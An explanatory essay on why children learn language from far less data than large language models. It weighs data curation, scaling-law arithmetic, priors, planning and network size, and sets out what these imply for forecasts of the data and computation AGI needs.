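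The engineers' filtering can remove most of their starting data. Yang and colleagues began with DCLM-baseline, a widely used collection of 4 trillion tokens that had already been filtered. About 80% of it was duplicates. Removing them left 769 billion tokens, and further cleaning and the removal of long documents left 482 billion. The educational pages that Velasco and Roque simplified came from FineWeb-Edu, whose makers had filtered the web for teaching value.

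The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) states that DatologyAI curated all the text for Trinity Large, a model trained on 17 trillion tokens. This included generating more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web pages. Training had three phases, each with a different mixture of data.

Later training adds examples from paid experts, which infants don't have. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel describes lawyers who draft realistic securities filings and specialists who turn old documents into polished Word files. These experts also explain their reasoning and write criteria for marking other answers. The models then practise on tasks that a program can grade, making hundreds or thousands of attempts at each, whereas a student might try a textbook problem once or twice.

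A child's data seem much less prepared by comparison. Parents do hold up cups and name them, but they also break off mid-sentence and talk about things that are out of sight. Tseltal children hear nearly six times as much talk meant for other people as talk meant for them. Nobody removes the repetition from a child's day. Children still need less data than language models, so the amount of preparation does not determine which learner needs less.

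Defenders of the caregiver view can answer that machines get the wrong kind of preparation. A parent responds to one child at one moment, while an AI company prepares trillions of tokens for a model that doesn't exist yet. The theory of teaching gives this answer some support, because teaching saves the most data when the teacher knows the learner. But in some ways engineers can know their learner better than parents can, since they can measure exactly how well a model predicts any sentence. Yu and Xiong used such measurements to aim their rewriting at what the model had not yet learned, and the whole procedure reduced the data needed by a factor of about five.

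## What follows for the data needs of artificial general intelligence

Selecting and rewriting text has reduced the data language models need by less than a factor of ten, but a model gets at least ten thousand times as many words as a child does, so something else must explain most of the gap. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can learn and do nearly any mental work people can. Estimates of how much data it will need depend on what explains the gap.

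### What engineers would have to supply

If children learn from a vast stream of raw sensory data, counting words understates how much data AGI needs, and engineers should add a childhood's worth of sight, sound and touch. This would raise the estimate but wouldn't delay AGI much, since every half hour people upload as many hours of video to YouTube as a child is awake in four years. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, doubts that the extra data would help, because adding pictures to language models hasn't greatly changed how fast they improve with more data, and training on robot data hasn't made models better at other tasks.

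On the caregiver view, engineers need better curricula, and the estimate falls by however much data a curriculum can save. If children instead learn efficiently because they select their own data, a machine should select its own too. The learner in the spilling-cup example needed much less data because it chose its own trials, but Gwern points out that real children don't choose like that. They watch the same video hundreds of times and explore a new game more or less at random.

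If inborn expectations matter most, engineers need better priors. A prior may take a lot of resources to find, but it reduces the data needed for everything the machine learns afterwards. It can be a goal as well as knowledge. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* proposes that evolution built many specific cost functions, which are measures of error that different parts of the brain learn to reduce. A reward for novelty is a simple example of an inborn goal. Agent57, a game-playing program with such a reward, beat the standard human score on all 57 games in a set of Atari games, including some in which points are so rare that random play hardly ever earns any.

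The last possibility is that children have a better learning method. AGI might then need only about as many words as a person hears, but nobody knows when researchers will discover that method.

### Patel's argument for a different curve

In June 2026, Patel argued for this last possibility. A person who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour will have encountered about 200 million words by adulthood, while the leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens are equivalent to about 25 trillion words, or 125,000 times the person's total.

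Patel argues that the senses don't explain why people need less data than current models, because blind and deaf people are just as intelligent. Patel also rejects evolution as an explanation, because the genome is too small to store a trained brain. Enlarging a network would reduce the data it needs, but by no more than about a factor of ten. Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve, meaning that their errors fall with additional data in a way that enlarging current models would not reproduce.

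Patel also cites the extra data needed to learn one new skill. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control within hours, but robots trained on millions of hours of recorded demonstrations still can't do complex, open-ended work by themselves.

Part of the reason may be how models practise. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and a program marks the result. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that a model can learn about three bits from each token of ordinary text. If it writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and is told only whether the answer was right, it learns at most one bit from the whole attempt. On the longest tasks, it may write a million tokens for that one bit. A student who gets a problem wrong can usually see which step failed, and so learns much more from each attempt.

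These figures are upper limits on what a model can learn, and one bit about whether a plan worked may be more useful than many bits about the wording of a web comment. But the figures suggest that part of the inefficiency comes from the training method, and a better prior wouldn't remove that part.

### Where the tenfold limit comes from

Patel's claim about larger networks follows from a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 in what researchers call the Chinchilla paper. *Algorithmic progress in language models* uses the same formula:

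*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>*a*</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>*b*</sup>

*L* is the model's average error when it predicts the next token, *N* is its number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. *E* is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the error due to the model's limited size, and the third is the error due to limited data. The exponents in the Chinchilla paper are about *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28.

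The limit follows in three steps:

1. The computation needed for training is proportional to *N* × *D*. At the best balance for a fixed amount of computation, making the model 1% larger and the data 1% smaller changes nothing. The size term falls by *a*% and the data term rises by *b*%, so *a* times the size term must equal *b* times the data term. The size term is therefore *b*/*a*, or 0.82, times the data term.
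2. The two terms together come to 1 + *b*/*a*, or 1.82, times the data term.
3. With unlimited parameters the size term disappears, so the data term can grow to 1.82 times its old value before the error is back where it started. Cutting the data by a factor of *k* multiplies the data term by *k*<sup>*b*</sup>. Setting *k*<sup>*b*</sup> equal to 1 + *b*/*a* gives *k* = (1 + *b*/*a*)<sup>1/*b*</sup>, which is about 8.5.

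Patel rounds this to ten and notes that other constants wouldn't change the kind of result. If both exponents were 0.3, for example, the limit would be almost exactly ten.

The calculation is correct, but it assumes that the formula still holds for networks far larger than any that Hoffmann and colleagues tested. It also assumes that size and data reduce the error separately, so a larger network gets no better at using each token. The formula covers only training in which the model sees each piece of text roughly once, and it gives the model's error at predicting text, which is not the same as intelligence.

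The least realistic assumption is that the model starts at the best balance of size and data. AI companies train smaller models on more text because small models are cheaper to run. According to *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, the leading models are up to 100 times "overtrained" by the Chinchilla standard. If this means 100 times as many tokens per parameter, the size term is about three times the data term instead of 0.82 times. Unlimited parameters would then reduce the data needed by a factor of 140 to 200, depending on whether the comparison is with a balanced model of the same size or one trained with the same amount of computation. Part of the data gap therefore exists because AI companies use more data than their methods require in order to save money.

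No brain has unlimited synapses, though. Samuel Knoche's LessWrong essay on the gap in data efficiency puts the human brain at 150 trillion synapses and one of the largest current models at a rumoured 10 trillion parameters. If a synapse is equivalent to a parameter, the brain is 15 times larger. By the formula, making a model 15 times larger would reduce the data it needs by a factor of about 4 if the original model had the best balance of size and data, and by a factor of 40 to 55 if the original was heavily overtrained.

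### Priors, size and imagined practice

Knoche argues that most of the gap disappears when the comparison is fair. The essay's best evidence about priors is an experiment by Dubey and colleagues (2018), who altered a simple video game. People normally finished it in under two minutes, because they assumed that ladders were for climbing and that spikes were dangerous. When the researchers disguised the objects so that these assumptions no longer helped, people took more than 20 minutes, and many resorted to memorising moves. Most of the changes hardly affected a program that learned a smaller version of the game from scratch, because it had none of these assumptions.

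The experiment shows that prior knowledge can reduce learning time at least tenfold, but not where that knowledge came from. Nobody is born knowing about ladders, so much of it must have come from earlier data, which should count toward the total data the person has learned from. People also kept their ability to see shapes and their expectation that objects persist, which may be why they still finished the game.

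Knoche's second explanation is network size, which would matter most for self-driving cars. A Tesla's computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters if each takes four bits. The brain has nearly 5,000 times that many synapses. A network that small may need far more driving data than a person does, however good its learning method.

The third explanation is planning with a learned model of the world. A system that can predict what its actions will do can practise in imagination and needs fewer real attempts. Knoche describes two examples:

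- EfficientZero V2 learned 26 Atari games from about two hours of play each and did better than the human benchmark on 15 of them. It did very badly at games that require long exploration with few rewards. At Private Eye it scored 100 points, compared with about 70,000 for people.
- Dreamer 4 learned to find diamonds in the game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play, without ever playing the real game. It did much better than earlier systems trained on 100 times as much data.

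Language models have no comparable way to practise in an imagined world. Knoche also notes that AI companies have had little reason to use data sparingly while new text was plentiful. Training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on an equal amount of new text, but adding new text has usually been more worthwhile.

On this account, most of the methods that would close the gap in data efficiency use more computation for each real example, so AGI might need much less data than current models but more computing power.

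### Byrnes's missing algorithm

Byrnes replied that no existing method can learn to drive as a teenager does, even with the same data. Suppose a general-purpose learning program spent 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then had 30 hours of driving practice. If it could then drive as well as a person, Byrnes argued, someone would already have built self-driving cars this way, because it would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

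Knoche answered that such a program might be too big for a car's computer, and gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Knoche agreed that some algorithmic ideas are missing but doesn't expect them to look exotic.

Byrnes also argues that imagined practice should count as experience. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games, played 40 million games against itself. Even if it needed only 100 games on a real board and could simulate the rest, Byrnes would still consider the 40 million an important fact about how it learns. People can't add millions of imagined games to their real experience, because a person who replays yesterday's game isn't paying attention to today's. A commenter suggested that people might run such simulations unconsciously and much faster than real time,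 but Byrnes finds this implausible.

This objection weakens the comparison between Dreamer 4 and a child. It matters less for estimating how much data AGI needs, because a computer can run millions of imagined games at once without new recordings.

Byrnes also disputes that the brain is effectively so large. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he estimates that its 100 trillion synapses hold at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, or 12.5 gigabytes, roughly the size of a small language model. If he is right, counting each synapse as a parameter is misleading, and the brain's size explains little of its data efficiency.

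In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argues that a fairly simple core of intelligence remains to be discovered, and that the brain proves it exists. Ordinary improvements to language models don't seem to be leading to it. Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that, apart from the transformer itself, changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have probably improved training efficiency less than tenfold. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* likewise reports that most of the innovations it tested produced a combined gain of less than tenfold. Byrnes expects a later kind of AI whose abilities don't depend on training data in the way that language models' abilities do.

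People who agree that something is missing can still disagree about when AGI will arrive. Yarrow Bouchard, whom Knoche cites, takes the gap as evidence that AGI isn't near, because nobody knows how to close it. Byrnes thinks that once someone finds the missing algorithm, very capable AI could follow suddenly and need only one gaming graphics card, even for training. Knoche thinks it would need at least a thousand times as much computing power.

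Nobody knows how different the new method would have to be. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* compares AI methods to an evolutionary tree, on which AGI and today's chatbots could share a recent or a distant common ancestor. AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, so the missing piece could be an addition to current systems rather than a replacement for them.

### Gwern's very large network

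Gwern proposes keeping neural networks but training them very differently. The network would have more than 10 trillion parameters, perhaps over 100 trillion, but would learn from only about 100 million words, roughly what BabyLM allows. The text would be as varied as possible, with almost no repetition. The learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the network, would repeatedly rise to very high levels and fall again.

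The idea comes partly from an effect called grokking. A small network trained on arithmetic problems may first memorise the answers, and so get all of those problems right but nearly all new ones wrong. If training continues long enough, it sometimes begins to solve new problems, because it has found a general method. Gwern suspects that current language models memorise so well that they rarely need to find such methods, while people forget most of what they read and have to rely on general rules.

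Patel's tenfold limit doesn't apply to this proposal, because the Chinchilla formula doesn't cover this kind of training. But there is no evidence for the proposal at any relevant scale. Gwern calls it speculative, knows of essentially no research on training language models with more than 10 trillion parameters, and suggests starting with a small network and the hardest arithmetic problems.

A full-sized test might not require an extraordinary amount of computation. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so one pass through 130 million tokens with 100 trillion parameters would take about 8 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, less than training GPT-3 took in 2020. Gwern expects that several passes might be necessary. Storing the parameters alone would take 200 terabytes at two bytes each.

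Even if Gwern's method works, it may not explain how children learn. The proposed text contains as little repetition as possible, while an infant sees the same few cups and faces day after day. The network would need carefully selected data as well as a new way of learning.

### A ledger for the gap

The table starts with a 100,000-fold gap, close to the one between Patel's adult and DeepSeek's model, and divides it by the factors that preparation and size might explain. The lower rows list evidence about what could account for the rest.

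| Item | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Gap to explain | 100,000 | Estimated from word and token counts |
| Better preparation | 1 to 10 | Measured in language models |
| Larger network | 4 to 200 | Calculated from the Chinchilla formula, not measured |
| **Left to explain** | **50 to 25,000** | Division |
| Priors | More than 10 | Measured in people playing one video game, as time |
| Other senses | Unknown | No measured saving in words |
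| Planning and other algorithms | Up to about 100 | Measured in Minecraft, against earlier systems |

The range for preparation is a high estimate of how much it helps the child. It comes from experiments that improved a model's training text, but the text that companies use is already heavily prepared. Some models also learned less from child-directed speech than from film subtitles, which would make the factor less than one.

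*Pretraining progress is mostly data* allows a rough check of this range. It trained small models on public text collections from successive years and found that the 2025 collection needed 12 times less computation than the 2019 one to reach the same test scores. By the Chinchilla formula, that corresponds to about four times less data, which is within the range. The gain may be smaller for large models, because poor text harms them less.

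The estimate for size is less certain. Its low end assumes a balanced model and a brain 15 times larger, while its high end assumes a heavily overtrained model and a brain of unlimited size. *Pre-training under infinite compute* reports the closest measurement, a 5.2-fold data saving, but it combined larger models with other changes to the learner.

Multiplying a factor of 10 from priors by a factor of 100 from planning gives 1,000, so Knoche could be right that known methods cover the remaining gap. But both factors come from games, and nobody has shown that they apply to language. They may also overlap, since a learned model of the world is a kind of prior for the next task. At the upper end, a factor of 25 would still be unexplained, which leaves room for the better algorithm that Byrnes expects.

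The contribution of the other senses is the hardest to estimate. Counting all sensory input in bytes, instead of counting only words, could eliminate the data gap between children and language models. But adding pictures from children's head cameras didn't help small models learn language. A learner that could use the same pictures might benefit greatly from them.

The starting figure is also questionable because it compares learners who know different things. A model trained on 33 trillion tokens knows far more facts than any adult, so some of its data went toward knowledge that people don't have. The gap can shrink greatly when both learners reach the same level, as it did between GPT-BERT and Pythia on English grammar. Nobody has managed anything similar for general reasoning.

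### The lifetime anchor

The child also appears in forecasts of how much computation AGI needs. In 2020, the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when someone could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, Cotra took the brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and used several biological quantities, or anchors, to estimate the computation required.

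The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain performs between birth and age 32. Using it to estimate what machines need means assuming they will learn about as efficiently as people do. According to Epoch AI, the anchor suggests a requirement of about 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetic operations. Cotra's final median for it was about 10<sup>28</sup>.

Cotra gave this anchor a weight of only 5% for two reasons. Human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. The estimate also implied a substantial chance that a system trained with as much computation as AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft II, would already be transformative.

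Most of the weight, 65%, went to anchors that assume a network as powerful as the brain but base its data needs on experience with machine learning. Their central estimates were 10<sup>32</sup>, 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> and 10<sup>37</sup> operations, depending on how long it takes to tell whether a change has helped. These estimates are ten thousand to a billion times the lifetime anchor's, largely because they assume that the machine needs far more data than a person. The dispute about children's data efficiency therefore also concerns which anchor to use.

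In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Byrnes examines the low estimate, assuming that engineers copy the brain's way of learning. A machine that learned this way would presumably need about as much data as a person. We could not assume the same of a machine that copied only the brain's size.

Cotra also had to guess how much worse machines were than brains, and settled on a factor of about 300, or 2.5 orders of magnitude. *Open Thread 422* reports David Schneider-Joseph's criticism that the guess relied on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. He argues that most of these would have given nearly the same answer 20 years earlier or later, so they contain little information about how well machines learned in 2020.

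Later figures show when AI passed the lifetime anchor. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts GPT-3's training at about 10<sup>23</sup> operations and says that "effective" computation, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power, has since grown 10.7-fold a year. At that rate, effective computation passed 10<sup>28</sup> operations in 2025 and will reach 10<sup>32</sup> in 2029.

No model trained by 2025 has changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution. If the estimate of the brain's computation is right, this is some evidence that machines still learn less efficiently than people. But the date when effective computation passes the lifetime anchor depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. The 10.7-fold rate includes a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cautions that most such gains might come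 from better data instead. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates algorithmic progress at only 1.6-fold a year when data and model size are fixed. With that figure, the date is no earlier than 2027.

### Expert work without childlike efficiency

Even a perfect explanation of how children learn would show only that learning from so little data is possible, not that AGI requires it. Models already do expert work in programming and mathematics after training on far more text than any expert has read. Patel asks readers to imagine someone who had to read every public program on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would train such a person, because they would be near retirement before they started work and could then work on only one project at a time. An AI company can justify the equivalent because it trains the model once and spreads the cost over billions of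 uses.

Knoche makes the same point about jobs. Even if machines always need 100 times as much data as people, a company can automate a job whenever collecting the data, training the model and running it cost less than the wages. People keep an advantage only where automation wouldn't save money and the work changes faster than anyone can retrain a model.

The amount of data AGI needs therefore depends on which skills it must have and how easy it is to record or check examples of them. Text and code are plentiful, and a computer can check many answers in mathematics. Physical skills are harder to record. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* points out that language models have memorised every book about driving but still can't drive a car. For skills like these, better data efficiency could make an otherwise unaffordable product practical.

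A child's word count is also too low a target for a machine expected to know what experts know. Suppose AGI had to master 1,000 professions, each requiring 200 million words, with no overlap between them. Even if it learned as efficiently as a person, it would need 200 billion words. DeepSeek's training text contains about 25 trillion words, 125 times as many. That leaves plenty of room for improvement, but much less than a comparison with one person suggests.

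Patel doubts that companies can prepare a model for everything a job involves, because some jobs, such as software engineering, regularly raise problems unlike anything in the training data. Patel would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026. According to Patel, the leading AI companies plan to automate AI research first and have the automated researchers work on data efficiency. If the plan succeeds, machines will become expert researchers before they can learn from as little data as a child does.
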